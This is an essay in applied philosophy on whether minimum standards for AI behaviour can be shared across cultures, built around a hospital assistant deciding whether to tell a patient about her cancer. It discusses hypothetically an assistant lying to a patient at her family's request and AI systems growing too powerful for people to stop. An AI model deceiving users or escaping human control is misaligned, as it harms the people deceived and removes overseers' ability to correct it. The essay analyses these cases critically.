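# Minimum standards for AI behaviour across cultures

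## What a minimum standard is, and where culture enters it

A minimum standard for the behaviour of AI systems is a requirement that every system within its scope must meet, whatever else its makers or customers want from it. A hospital, a bank and a school may each add their own requirements, but none of them may weaken the minimum. Candidates include "do not help anyone make a nerve agent" and "do not deceive the user". Whether the same minimum could apply everywhere is a practical question, because a few companies train the large models behind most AI assistants, and organisations in very different societies use those models. People in those societies disagree about many moral questions, including some that a minimum standard would have to settle.

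We can test the ideas on one case. A woman has had a scan at a hospital where an AI assistant has access to her record and answers patients' questions. The scan shows cancer, and her family, who heard first, have asked the staff not to tell her. She asks the assistant what her scan shows.

Requests like this family's are common. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia*, a review of research, reports that relatives often ask doctors to conceal a cancer diagnosis and that doctors tend to tell the next of kin first. Families in American hospitals make the same request. I.M. Matters' *Cultural differences complicate a terminal cancer diagnosis* (2008) describes an 83-year-old woman of Russian descent whose two sons insisted that the doctor keep the diagnosis from her. They feared she might become suicidal, and they said people in Russia consider it cruel to tell someone she has terminal cancer.

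### Floors, defaults, ideals and rules for companies

A default is what a system does until someone with the authority to change it does so. A hospital's AI assistant might explain every result in plain language and add survival statistics, and a patient who finds the statistics upsetting could reasonably switch them off. If the hospital could switch off "do not deceive the user" in the same way, that rule would also be a default, however it was worded.

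An ideal describes what the best assistant would do, such as noticing that she is alone at eleven at night, choosing its words well, and finding out what she already suspects. Systems can meet an ideal to varying degrees, but a minimum standard has to be something a system either meets or doesn't, so minimum standards tend to seem rather unambitious.

Rules about how developers are governed apply to the company rather than to the assistant's behaviour. A law may oblige a company to publish its test results, hire an outside auditor and report accidents. The company could comply and still ship an assistant that tells the woman her scan is clear. The "red lines" that some developers publish are closer to a minimum standard. They are prohibitions on conduct that no user, customer or government may override.

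In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, drew a related distinction between two conceptions of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. A minimalist conception ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, while a maximalist one aims at the correct or best scheme, for one society or for the whole world. A floor resembles the minimalist conception because people can accept it without settling which scheme is best. But minimalism is a goal for the whole design of a system, while a floor leaves everything above it open, so a developer with maximalist ambitions could adopt one as well.

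Gabriel does not want to stop at minimalism, because a safe and reliable system might still fall far short of what people truly want. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to find the true moral theory. He also worries that engineers may struggle to guarantee rights, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, in systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward. He was writing in 2020 about the methods of that time. A minimum standard is still a limit of this kind, so agreeing on its text does not ensure that a system will keep to it.

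### Pluralism, relativism and reasonable disagreement

Arguments about culture and AI often run these ideas together, and they make quite different claims.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. In the hospital, honesty towards the woman matters, as does sparing her terror, and perhaps also her family's wish to look after its own. A pluralist holds that something of real worth is lost whichever way the staff decide. This conflict doesn't require a difference between cultures, since a single doctor can feel all of it. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, contrast pluralism with monism, the belief in one ultimate moral truth. They add that a pluralist need not treat all values as equal, because circumstances can give one of them priority.

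Moral relativism holds that a moral judgement is true or valid only relative to a culture or outlook. "She ought to be told" might be true in Los Angeles and false somewhere else, with no further fact about which place is right. Johnson and colleagues describe relativism as denying that shared standards are possible, which is a stronger claim than the definition requires. Every culture might happen to condemn the same act, and a minimum standard could be based on that agreement. But a relativist would have no grounds for holding a society to the standard after its outlook had changed.

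Reasonable disagreement is the fact that people who reason competently and in good faith go on disagreeing about morality. Two careful doctors might argue about this patient for thirty years even if one of them is right. They might disagree even if both care only about her wellbeing, because one thinks the news will crush her and the other doesn't.

Evidence can narrow that last kind of dispute. *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) followed 12,327 breast cancer patients in Shanghai. It paired patients who knew their diagnosis with patients who did not, matching on age, stage of disease, surgery and a few other factors. Five-year survival was 79% among those who knew and 74% among those who did not. The study can't show that knowing helped, because families may conceal the diagnosis in the worst cases, and the registry had no clear stage for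 40% of the patients who did not know. But it is some evidence against the fear that knowing hastens death.

Someone defending a minimum standard has to respond differently to reasonable disagreement and to relativism. When people reasonably disagree, the defender needs terms they can accept from different starting points, which is the idea behind John Rawls's "overlapping consensus". A relativist challenges the authority of any such terms over people who reject them, so the defender has to justify that authority.

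### What people think a patient should hear

The best-known measurement of the disagreement is *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995), a paper in the medical journal JAMA. It reports a survey of 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, with 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers of the same background as the respondent asked the questions in private. Respondents imagined a patient with cancer that had spread and that the physician believed incurable. They were asked whether the physician should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the physician should say that the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support.

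| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient decides about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group wanted the family told. The groups disagreed about whether the patient should be told too, and ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or age did. Opinion also varied within groups. Among Korean Americans, 52% of those aged 80 or under favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 25% of those who were older. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured it, compared with 60% of the rest. A hospital that programmed its assistant with a "Korean-American rule" would go against the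 wishes of about half of its Korean-American patients, whichever rule it chose. Blackhall and colleagues say they do not want separate moral rules for different ethnic groups. They recommend that doctors ask each patient whether she wants the information herself or would prefer her family to handle it.

Their sample was elderly, urban and Californian, and they recruited it by quota rather than at random. The data are also more than thirty years old, and attitudes to this question can change fast, even when they seem settled. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American physicians did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated it in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them.

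Korea has moved in the same direction. *Telling to the Diagnosis of Cancer to Terminally Ill Patients*, by Hong, gives a disclosure rate of 65% in a 1979 survey and 81.8% in one from 1990. *The Attitudes of Cancer Patients and Their Families*, by Yun, Lee and colleagues (2004), found that 96.1% of Korean cancer patients thought patients should be told of a terminal illness, compared with 76.9% of relatives. The nearest thing to a follow-up of Blackhall's Korean-American group is a small study, *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness* (2021), in which 23 of 26 volunteers aged 65 and over, interviewed in New York, agreed that doctors should tell patients about cancer.

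The newest figures come from Saudi Arabia, where Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*) surveyed patients, relatives, doctors and shoppers in Jeddah between 2019 and 2021. Overall, 90.5% wanted the patient to know her diagnosis, but only 25% of the public and 7% of the healthcare staff wanted patients to be told of a poor prognosis. The paper's groups add up to 743 people rather than the stated total of 737, but the discrepancy is too small to change these percentages much.

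Only the American doctors answered a repeated survey, so these numbers do not form a single trend. Practice may also lag behind opinion. In the Shanghai records of He and colleagues, the share of patients who knew their diagnosis barely rose, from 75% of those diagnosed before 2006 to 77% of those diagnosed in 2012–2016. What relatives want for a patient may also differ from what the patient wants, and even from what the relatives would want for themselves. In *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives’ Point of View*, a study of 100 caregivers in Türkiye, 67% did not want the patient to hear about likely decline and death, yet 71% said they would want to know if they were ill themselves.

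### Lying, silence and referral

Blackhall and colleagues asked whether a physician should tell the patient, but not what the physician should do if the patient asks, or whether the physician may say that all is well. Someone who answers "no, don't tell her" might still be appalled by a lie. The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005) quotes a Tokyo doctor, Ko Kawagoe, who makes this distinction: he informs the family first and stays silent if they wish it, but he will not lie to a patient who asks him for the truth.

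A person lies by asserting what they believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system believes anything, but a minimum standard can define lying without settling that question. Under such a standard, an assistant lies if it states something that contradicts the record it has retrieved. "Your scan is clear" is a lie if the record shows otherwise, and "I have no access to your results" is a lie if the assistant has access. A designer is probably more likely to build in the second lie, because it sounds modest.

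Silence is harder to classify. An assistant that never raises the subject of the scan hasn't deceived anyone, but once the patient has asked about it, silence can mislead her. If the assistant confirms her next appointment and skips her question, she may well conclude that nobody found anything.

The assistant can also answer truthfully by referring the woman to her doctor: "Your doctor goes through scan results with patients in person, and I can ask her to come today." This tells the woman that there is a result and who can explain it. But if the doctor intends to lie, the assistant has helped to deceive the woman, even though everything it said was true. Referral also stops being neutral if the hospital lets the assistant read out good results and refer only the bad ones, because patients will soon work out what a referral means. To keep it neutral, the hospital has to have the assistant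 refer every question about a scan.

### Three readings of "culturally variable"

Someone who says that a minimum standard should be culturally variable may mean that there is one fixed minimum, with variation above it. "Do not deceive the user" then applies everywhere and means the same thing, and no hospital may have the assistant say that the scan is clear when it isn't. The family's request can still affect who breaks the news, when, and who else is in the room. Most of Malli and colleagues' respondents wanted the head of the medical team to do it face to face, beginning with the words "Allah's will". A hospital in Jeddah could arrange that, while one in Los Angeles could let the assistant read out the report. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, an interview study with 41 family members, Chinese relatives described deciding together, leading the first disclosure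 themselves and adjusting what they said as treatment went on. A fixed minimum allows this too, provided that the assistant refers the patient to the doctor if she asks in the meantime, and doesn't deny that there is anything to tell.

On another reading, there is one minimum, but what meets it differs by culture. Whether a phrase deceives depends on what the hearer takes it to mean. According to *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, doctors in some cultures often soften their language to shield patients from a terminal diagnosis. Suppose the assistant tells a patient, "There is a growth, and the doctors want to treat it soon." This informs her of the diagnosis if patients in her culture commonly understand it to mean cancer, but misleads her if they take it at face value.

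Consent can make a similar difference. Blackhall and colleagues argue that a patient who chooses to leave the news to her family is still exercising her autonomy. Suppose an assistant asked her at admission who should hear her results, and she said "my son". It could later keep quiet about them without deceiving her. If she then asked about the scan, it would have to check whether she had changed her mind.

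On the most permissive reading, the minimums themselves can differ between countries. One country might prohibit an assistant from deceiving the user, while another makes an exception for keeping a grave diagnosis from a patient at her family's request. An assistant in the second country could tell the patient that her scan is clear and still meet the standard. The only common minimum is then whatever the local ones happen to share.

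It can be hard to tell whether two places meet the same minimum in different ways or have different minimums. If local custom decides what counts as deception, a hospital could declare that a loving falsehood doesn't count, and two places with the same written rule would have different minimums. It helps to ask what the patient believes afterwards. Custom can change how she understands the words, so different wording can meet the same requirement. But if she goes home thinking she is healthy, and never agreed to have the truth withheld, the requirement itself has changed.

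### Where variation gets into a rule

Variation can enter through a rule's wording. "Do not lie to the user" permits silence, "do not deceive the user" forbids misleading silence, and "keep the user informed" would require disclosure, yet a hospital with any of these could claim to have an honesty rule. Translation can also change a rule's meaning. Blackhall and colleagues guarded against this by having their questionnaire translated into Korean and Spanish and then back into English by an independent agency. People who write AI rules could take the same precaution.

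The same wording can still mean different things across cultures, and in this case the meaning of "user" may vary as much as that of "deceive". Kawagoe told The Japan Times that Americans feel knowing the truth is "my decision", while in Japan it is more "our decision". If "user" means the patient together with her family, an assistant that has informed her son has arguably informed the user.

The weight given to each rule is harder to see from outside. Two hospitals can adopt "do not deceive the user" and "do not cause serious harm" in the same words, with the same meanings, and rank them differently. The difference shows only when the two rules conflict, as in the case of the 83-year-old woman, whose sons feared suicide.

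Exceptions can matter more than the rule they qualify. *Death is inevitable*, a report from a workshop on end-of-life care, notes that Israel's Patient's Rights Law requires physicians to give the information a reasonable patient would need for an informed decision, but also provides an exception. American practice has traditional exceptions too. Ordinary opinion seems to work the same way. In the group that Malli and colleagues label cancer patients (it appears to include relatives), 84% wanted the patient to know her diagnosis, yet 43% also agreed that a physician should withhold information at a family member's request, which could keep her from learning it.

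Finally, people may keep the same rule for different reasons. American bioethicists have defended disclosure by appealing to the patient's autonomy, while Malli and colleagues cite the Quran's instruction to "speak words of appropriate justice". This fits Michael Walzer's contrast between "thin" morality, the few ideas that societies share, and the "thick" moralities that surround them. The reasons matter because they guide people through cases that nobody considered when the rule was written. If honesty matters because it gives the patient control over her own life, she can presumably give up some of that control, but her permission makes no difference if false speech is wrong in itself. Assistants built on those two grounds might behave identically for years and then differ when a patient asks to be told that her scan is fine, whatever it shows.

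## Arguments that all cultures share a moral minimum

Cultures that disagree about what to tell a cancer patient might still agree on a few more basic moral standards. Some philosophers who think so start from what people need to live together at all. Others start from the wrongs that people recognise when they happen to strangers, or from what the major traditions already teach. Their arguments lead to different lists of shared standards, and to different answers for a patient who asks what her scan shows.

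### What people need in order to live together

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart set out the best-known argument from human needs in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Older theories of natural law held that reason can discover how people ought to live by working out the proper end of human life. Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect in that end, and Aquinas included the knowledge of God, but people have disputed both. Hart followed Hobbes and Hume in keeping only survival. He claimed only that nearly everyone wants to survive, not that people are meant to. He thought that anyone asking how people should live together takes this desire for granted.

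He then adds five facts about people and their surroundings, which he calls truisms:

- People can easily injure and kill one another, so any society needs rules that restrict violence.
- Nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long, since even the strongest has to sleep. Everyone therefore has something to gain from mutual restraint.
- People are neither angels, who wouldn't need such rules, nor devils, who wouldn't keep them.
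- Food and shelter are scarce and take work, so there has to be some form of property, though not necessarily private property. People also divide up the work and trade, so they need to be able to rely on promises.
- Some people are too short-sighted or weak-willed to keep the rules unaided. Without sanctions, those who obeyed would be at the mercy of those who cheated.

Hart used the term "minimum content of natural law" for rules that protect persons, property and promises. He argued that facts about human life give people reasons to have these rules, and he separated this from causal claims, such as the claim that a society with neglected children can't sustain a moral code. His argument depends on those facts, so some of the reasons would disappear if people had shells or drew their food from the air as plants do.

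Hart's list does not include a rule against lying. A society has to be able to enforce promises, but it could do that and still let doctors lie to dying patients. In 1961, nearly all American physicians kept cancer diagnoses from their patients, and this did not threaten the society's survival.

The philosopher Sissela Bok also appeals to survival in *Common Values*, a book that grew out of lectures she gave in 1994. According to the bookseller Menrva Books, she argues that even the earliest human communities had to work out certain values to survive and thrive. Ethics Sage's *The Search for a Common Set of Moral Values* summarises these as basic duties of care and reciprocity, limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, and norms of fair procedure for settling conflicts. Bok accepts that no culture could live by these alone, and offers them as common ground from which cultures can start talking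 to each other.

It seems reasonable for Bok to include a limit on deceit, since a group whose members couldn't trust each other's reports about food or danger wouldn't last long. But to survive, a group only needs its members to tell the truth most of the time about things that others depend on. That need doesn't settle whether a family may deceive a dying mother.

### Hart's premises and AI systems

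Hart was writing about people living together, and an AI system isn't vulnerable in the way his first truism describes. If someone damages the hospital's assistant, the developer can restore it from a copy. But the patient is still vulnerable, so the reason for a rule against harming her still applies.

In Hart's account, people keep the rule partly because they benefit when others do the same. The assistant gains nothing from the patient's restraint, so people who do have something to lose must make the rule and build it into the system.

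Approximate equality is harder to judge. An assistant that the hospital can switch off does not dominate anyone, but it doesn't need sleep, and copies of it can talk to thousands of patients at once. Hart imagined people so much stronger than the rest that they had little to gain from compromise. He thought the weak could then only submit on the best terms they could get, and he saw something similar in relations between powerful and weak states. If AI systems became too powerful for people to stop, his argument would give no reason to expect mutual restraint, so people would have to settle the terms beforehand.

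Limited altruism certainly describes the people who give the assistant instructions, and it may also describe the assistant, depending on how its developer trained it. For example, a hospital may want a quiet ward, and a patient's relatives may want to avoid a painful conversation. Even a perfectly kind assistant would therefore sometimes receive orders it ought to refuse, and it would need to know which ones.

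An AI assistant needs no food, but scarcity still matters because its actions can affect what patients own. If it can book treatment or make payments, it can waste their money or break a commitment made to them. Limited understanding also applies to it, since it makes mistakes. But Hart's remedy, punishment, was meant for people tempted to cheat. A fine does not deter a chatbot, so any penalty has to fall on the developer or the hospital, which can then change the system.

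A minimum standard for AI behaviour can protect people even if Kieran Setiya, a philosopher quoted in City Journal, is right that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". Building codes protect people on staircases, though a staircase has no reason to comply. Hart's argument therefore supports some rules for AI systems in every country, because the people who use them can be hurt, robbed and let down everywhere. The part of his argument about mutual advantage does not apply to AI systems.

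### Recognising a wrong from far away

The political theorist Michael Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with a television clip from late 1989 of people marching through Prague, some with signs that read "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer knew little about their culture, but he understood the signs at once and felt he could have joined the march. The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying to them, and an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the party elite. They weren't defending a theory of truth or Rawls's theory of justice.

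In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer argues that "Morality is thick from the beginning". People learn what justice is along with their own history, religion and institutions. He had once described cultures as starting from a core morality and elaborating it differently, but he says this gets the order wrong. Thin, or minimal, morality becomes visible in a crisis, when people need outsiders to understand them and their words temporarily lose their local associations. Walzer sees this minimal morality as the sum of the occasions on which outsiders recognise what they see.

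He thinks that if we collected those occasions and looked for what they had in common, we would probably get a list of prohibitions on murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. These prohibitions matter intensely to people, and "thin" only means that the list leaves out most of morality. The list also can't stand alone, because it consists of features that recur in full moralities.

Walzer's own example shows how much his minimum leaves out. When the marchers go home and design a health care system, he expects them to do what fits their history and not to insist that anyone else copy it. So most of what a hospital decides about its assistant would lie outside the minimum. In Prague, a government was also deceiving its citizens, which is rather different from two sons protecting their mother. People elsewhere might sympathise with a woman who said "the hospital's computer told me I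 was well", but this is a guess.

### What the traditions already teach

Hans Küng, a Swiss Catholic theologian, looked for the minimum in religious teaching. He drafted the longest part of the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993), a declaration for a meeting of religious leaders in Chicago. The declaration asserts that the religions already agree on a minimum of binding values. Its two basic principles are that every human being must be treated humanely and that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. From these it derives directives not to kill, steal, lie or commit sexual immorality. In 2018 the Parliament added a directive against greed, which includes care for the Earth.

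Under the second principle, the Golden Rule, what relatives should tell a patient depends on what they would want to hear themselves. At least 38 of the 100 Turkish caregivers mentioned earlier must have wanted to keep from the patient what they would want to hear themselves, so under this rule they should reconsider. But a relative who would rather not know should keep the information from the patient. The rule works better for deciding whether to ask patients what they wish to hear. Most people would want to be asked, so they should ask the patient.

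Roger Ames, Jin Young Lim and Steven Yang brought together philosophers from a wider range of traditions in *Formulating a Minimalist Morality for a New Planetary Order* (2025), which draws on Confucian, Buddhist, Indian, Islamic, Ubuntu, Japanese, European and Jewish thought. The book follows a 2022 conference, and the Berggruen Institute's *Tianxia III Conference Report* credits Walzer's *Thick and Thin* with inspiring that conference. The organisers also drew on the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who starts from *tianxia*, a classical Chinese term for the whole world, rather than from competing nation states. Walzer's own chapter is titled *Liberal formulation of a minimalist morality. The moral minimum* (2025). The label "liberal" is consistent with *Thick and Thin*, where he denied that any statement of the minimum could be culturally neutral.

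Ames proposes a Confucian candidate, family feeling, as a universal minimum and wants to bring it into politics, according to the abstract of *On Roger Ames’s ‘The Confucian Concept of the Political’*, a commentary on his work. Many political philosophers distrust family feeling in politics because favouring relatives makes it harder to treat everyone equally. In the hospital case, family feeling would give the sons a real claim to a say in what happens to their mother, but it wouldn't obviously allow them to have someone lie to her.

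May Sim's chapter in the same volume considers Confucians together with Daoists, whose differences make it risky to speak of one Chinese minimum. Confucian ethics emphasises relationships, with stronger duties to those who are closest. Some passages in the *Zhuangzi*, a classical Daoist text, attack the Confucian virtues of benevolence and righteousness, treating preoccupation with them as a sign that something has already gone wrong and as an obstacle to what people would do spontaneously. The programme of the Berggruen Institute's *Tianxia Conference 2022* lists a talk by Hans-Georg Moeller called "Minimalist Amorality". A Daoist who agreed with the *Zhuangzi* passages might be gentle and honest in practice and still object to drawing up a list of minimum standards.

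### Is a shared minimum too vague to guide anyone?

Almost everyone can accept the rule "treat people humanely", and the sons of the woman with cancer would say they were following it. Once the rule is precise enough to determine what the hospital should do, some people may no longer accept it. This is the usual objection to moral minimums, and it applies to some proposals more than others.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Does it forbid telling the woman that her scan is clear? |
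|---|---|---|
| Hart | Societies, whose rules then bind their members | No, it has no general rule against lying |
| Walzer | Societies and governments first | Perhaps; it forbids deceit, but his example is a government's |
| Bok | Individuals, and institutions that settle conflicts | Probably, though her sons could appeal to the duty of care |
| Parliament of the World's Religions | Individuals, organisations, states and religions | Yes, and it states no exception |
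| Ames | Family members first, then political life | Unclear |

Only the Parliament's declaration gives a definite yes. It denies that any person or institution, which would include a hospital, has the right to lie to other human beings. But it also concedes that a universal consensus on bioethics and several other fields "will be difficult to attain", and it invites physicians, among others, to write their own codes. The declaration seems to anticipate that people who agree on its wording will disagree about cases like this one.

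The Berkley Center's *The Global Ethic* defends the abstract wording as deliberate, because it lets each religion restate the directives in terms that mean something to its followers. Abstract wording is less useful to a developer, who has to turn the directives into something an assistant can follow and decide the hard cases using their own judgement.

Walzer has a better answer, which is that people can often identify a gross wrong without agreeing on what would be right. When the prophet Isaiah condemns "grinding the face of the poor", we know he is describing an injustice, although we disagree about what the poor are owed. Likewise, neither an assistant that refuses to help someone poison a village well nor the person who wrote the rule against it needs a theory of the good society.

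The objection also equates thin rules with vague ones. "Do not tell a patient who asks that her scan is clear when the record shows cancer" covers much less than "Do not deceive" but is more precise. The narrow rule might even win wider support, because it leaves out silence, euphemism and who should break the news. Kawagoe, the Tokyo doctor who keeps silent but won't lie, could accept it. A minimum made of such rules would guide an assistant quite well in the cases its writers had foreseen, but poorly in others.

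### Does wide acceptance make a norm right?

People in slave-owning societies, including many thoughtful ones, often regarded slavery as normal. If wide acceptance were enough to make a norm right, slavery would have been right until opinion changed.

Hart acknowledges that his argument is particularly vulnerable on this point. A society must protect some of its members to last, but it need not protect all of them. It needs enough people to accept its rules willingly, and those people can use the resulting power to oppress everyone else. Hart recalls the scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Aunt Sally, on hearing that a steamboat explosion has killed a black man, says it was lucky because "sometimes people do get hurt". He cites Nazi Germany and South Africa as recent parallels.

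But Hart was trying to explain why certain rules recur in law and morality, not to show that a society with his minimum is just. He held that a law can be valid and still be wicked. This answers the objection, but it also weakens any attempt to justify a minimum standard from his premises alone.

Walzer's moral minimum depends on whether outsiders can understand the complaints of people who have been wronged. Someone who starts from Walzer can therefore argue that the apparent agreement about slavery was never complete, because most of the people who accepted it were not enslaved. I think this is right, but it assumes that the slave's complaint counts as much as the master's comfort, and a survey of opinion can't supply that moral premise.

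The Parliament's declaration openly states such a premise, that every human being has an inalienable dignity, whatever their race, sex or origin. Its drafters could not have drawn this from the history of the religions alone, since several of them tolerated slavery for centuries. They needed some standard for choosing which teachings to treat as the real ones.

In the hospital case, the company, the managers and both sons might all be happy with an assistant that tells the woman her scan is clear. But she is the only person who would be deceived, and nobody can ask for her agreement without revealing the secret. They could have asked her before the scan whether she wanted to know the result, which would have been a better test of the arrangement than her relatives' approval.

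Acceptance still matters because a standard that nearly everyone rejected would probably fail, however good the arguments for it were. Hart points out that force alone can't keep a system of rules going, because someone has to be willing to apply the force. Besides acceptance, a standard's defenders need a separate reason to think it is right.

### Whose minimum is it?

A group can also mistake its own morality for everyone's. Critics who make this charge could point to how the global ethic was drafted. Hinduism Today's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) reported that the assembled leaders did not accept Küng's text "as is". They wanted it to reflect more divergent views, and they wanted to help create it rather than only sign it. Dennis McCann, in *Toward a Global Ethic*, acknowledges that it is awkward to defend in Asia a text that a Swiss theologian wrote for a meeting in Chicago, but he thinks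 the text is still relevant in Asia.

The Berkley Center replies that Küng consulted students, colleagues and religious leaders from many traditions, and that the Parliament's leaders gathered comments from more than a hundred people. According to Kosmos Journal's introduction to Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993), 143 religious leaders signed the declaration. This is a serious answer, but people who comment on a draft have less influence than the person who chooses its subject.

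The declaration also includes some principles that not everyone shares. The Berkley Center notes that it avoids abortion and same-sex marriage because they remain contested, but calls for equal partnership between men and women, which the Center says still lacks support in much of the world. Equal partnership may well belong in a global ethic, but not because everyone already agrees on it.

Walzer concedes that a moral minimum is not culturally neutral. He compares the hope for a neutral one to Esperanto, which was meant for everyone but is much closer to European languages than to any others. He says Americans and Europeans will write their minimum in the language of rights, and he assumes that others can translate it. On this view, a rule's origin does not discredit it as long as people elsewhere can find support for it in their own morality.

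Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, looks for the shared minimum in a procedure in which people settle moral questions by arguing on fair terms. Walzer answers that these terms are demanding, because they require speakers who are free, equal and safe from domination. Anyone who accepts these terms has accepted much of democratic morality before the discussion begins.

Another remedy is to ask people from several traditions to write their own lists and compare them, roughly as the 2025 volume does. The comparison can reveal omissions. Neither Hart nor Walzer lists anything like family feeling, for example, though Bok's duties of care come close. But someone still has to decide how to combine the lists. Requiring a rule to appear on every list would leave the minimum empty, because the Daoist declines to write one, while accepting every rule that appears on any list would produce more than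 a minimum.

### What can be known without asking people

Hart argues that a society with no rules about violence, property or promises won't last if its people want to go on living, can be killed, and depend on scarce goods and each other's work. Because the argument doesn't rely on surveys of moral opinion, we can be fairly confident that it holds even in places no researcher has visited. We can't infer from it how far the rules' protection extends, or what people there believe about anything else.

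The other arguments depend more on facts about what people believe. Walzer says that almost anyone would recognise what the Prague marchers wanted, but his evidence is mainly his own reaction and that of people like him. Prague is also culturally close to them, as he notes, so it is a fairly easy test. Scholars can read religious texts to check the Parliament's claim that most religions teach against lying, but the texts won't show what believers count as a lie or when they would excuse one. Surveys and anthropologists' comparisons of many societies can test some of this.

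A developer could therefore defend a rule against helping with murder in any country without surveying people there. To defend the rule about the scan, it would need to find out how patients there understand the assistant's words and whether they want to know what the scan shows. It would also need an argument for putting the patient's wishes ahead of her family's.

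## How people who disagree could accept one standard

People who disagree about what a family owes a dying mother are unlikely to accept an argument that starts from one side's view. Gabriel therefore looks for fair principles instead of the true moral theory, which developers would have to impose on anyone they couldn't persuade. His 2020 paper sets out three ways to choose fair principles. Developers could look for principles that existing moral outlooks already support, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or combine people's actual views by a vote or some other rule.

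### The same rules for different reasons

The first method starts from the moral and religious outlooks people already hold and seeks an overlapping consensus, in which each outlook supports the same principles for its own reasons. The principles need only cover one subject, such as what AI systems may do to their users. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to get better terms. For example, a company that avoids deceiving users only to keep its licence has accepted a truce.

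Gabriel first considers letting each society apply its own principles of justice, as Americans did when they judged parole algorithms by the standards of their own criminal justice system. He doesn't think this is enough. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and even decent societies come into conflict because their ideas of right and wrong differ. AI, like the internet, may also be hard to divide by country. He therefore turns to human rights, which people already support for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others think rights have a good record of preventing harm.

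Rights that demand more have less support. Most people accept rights not to be harmed, but these only rule actions out. Far fewer support rights to health care or education, which would give developers goals to work towards. This difference in support matters less for a minimum standard than for a complete design, since a minimum is mostly meant to rule actions out.

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues defend human rights in this limited role in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They regard respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, and concede that the language of rights may leave out collective goods and fair distribution. They answer the charge that human rights are imperialist by pointing out that anti-colonial movements used them to resist outside interference. This history is good evidence that people outside the West have found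 rights useful, but it doesn't show that they agree on what a right requires of a chatbot. Gabriel himself thought in 2020 that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) was hopeful that people with incompatible beliefs could agree on norms of conduct and be content to disagree about why those norms are right. But he thought that Western talk of rights combines a legal form with a philosophy, and that people elsewhere might want to separate them. In the legal form, a protection belongs to a person, who can help enforce it and can in principle waive it. The philosophy gives great weight to individuals and their consent. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, attacked both together for dissolving communities. Taylor could imagine a society adopting either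 without the other, though he suspected that both would need changes.

Two countries could both agree to the standard "do not deceive patients" while one understands it as a patient's right and the other as a general prohibition. The difference matters for the hospital's assistant, because the patient could waive the right but not the prohibition.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could name the value behind a shared norm. "Dignity" comes from a particular Western tradition, and "well-being", which the Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma preferred, may be too vague. Taylor didn't think this mattered, because people only need to agree on the norms to reach a consensus.

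Taylor wrote the paper for a workshop in Bangkok. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports that another participant, Donald Emmerson, cautioned that people in authoritarian states have little room to reach such a consensus. A government's signature on an AI standard is therefore weak evidence that its citizens accept it.

### A shorter list of rights

Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) proposes a much shorter list of human rights than the Universal Declaration. It includes life (with security and the means of subsistence), freedom from slavery and forced occupation, enough liberty of conscience to protect religion and thought, personal property, and similar treatment of similar cases, but it leaves out equal political rights. Rawls wanted a list that a society could honour without becoming a liberal democracy, even if, for example, the society favoured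 one religion but consulted all the groups in it. He also kept the list short because a state that violates these rights loses its claim to be left alone by other states.

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen agrees that liberals should demand less of other societies than of their own. In *Minimalism About Human Rights*, he argues that a society which represents its members' interests has some claim to govern itself, even by standards that outsiders think unjust. Its members may also have a duty to obey laws that are not fully just, which gives outsiders a reason to hold back. But he rejects the writer Michael Ignatieff's argument that toleration limits human rights to protection from torture, killing and other bodily harm. Cohen argues that a list of human rights need not be short to avoid relying on any one religion or philosophy. It could include education and health care and still leave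 everyone to find their own reasons for accepting it.

So a minimum standard for AI could be neutral about people's reasons for accepting it and still cover more than nerve agents and murder. How strict it should be depends partly on the penalty for a breach. If regulators would withdraw an assistant from every market after a breach, they should limit the minimum to conduct that deserves this penalty. Rawls's list has no rule against lying to a patient.

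### Choosing without knowing who you are

The veil of ignorance removes the information that the first method relies on. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. They know only general facts, which for Gabriel's purpose must include what the technology does. Nobody can design the rules to favour themselves, so whatever they choose is fair. Gabriel expects them to want safe AI, to forbid actions that benefit nobody and, more tentatively, to keep opportunities for human control. They might also insist that AI should benefit the world's worst-off people. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* reports experiments with the method and says that one advantage of choosing principles is that people can understand them more easily than datasets of individual choices.

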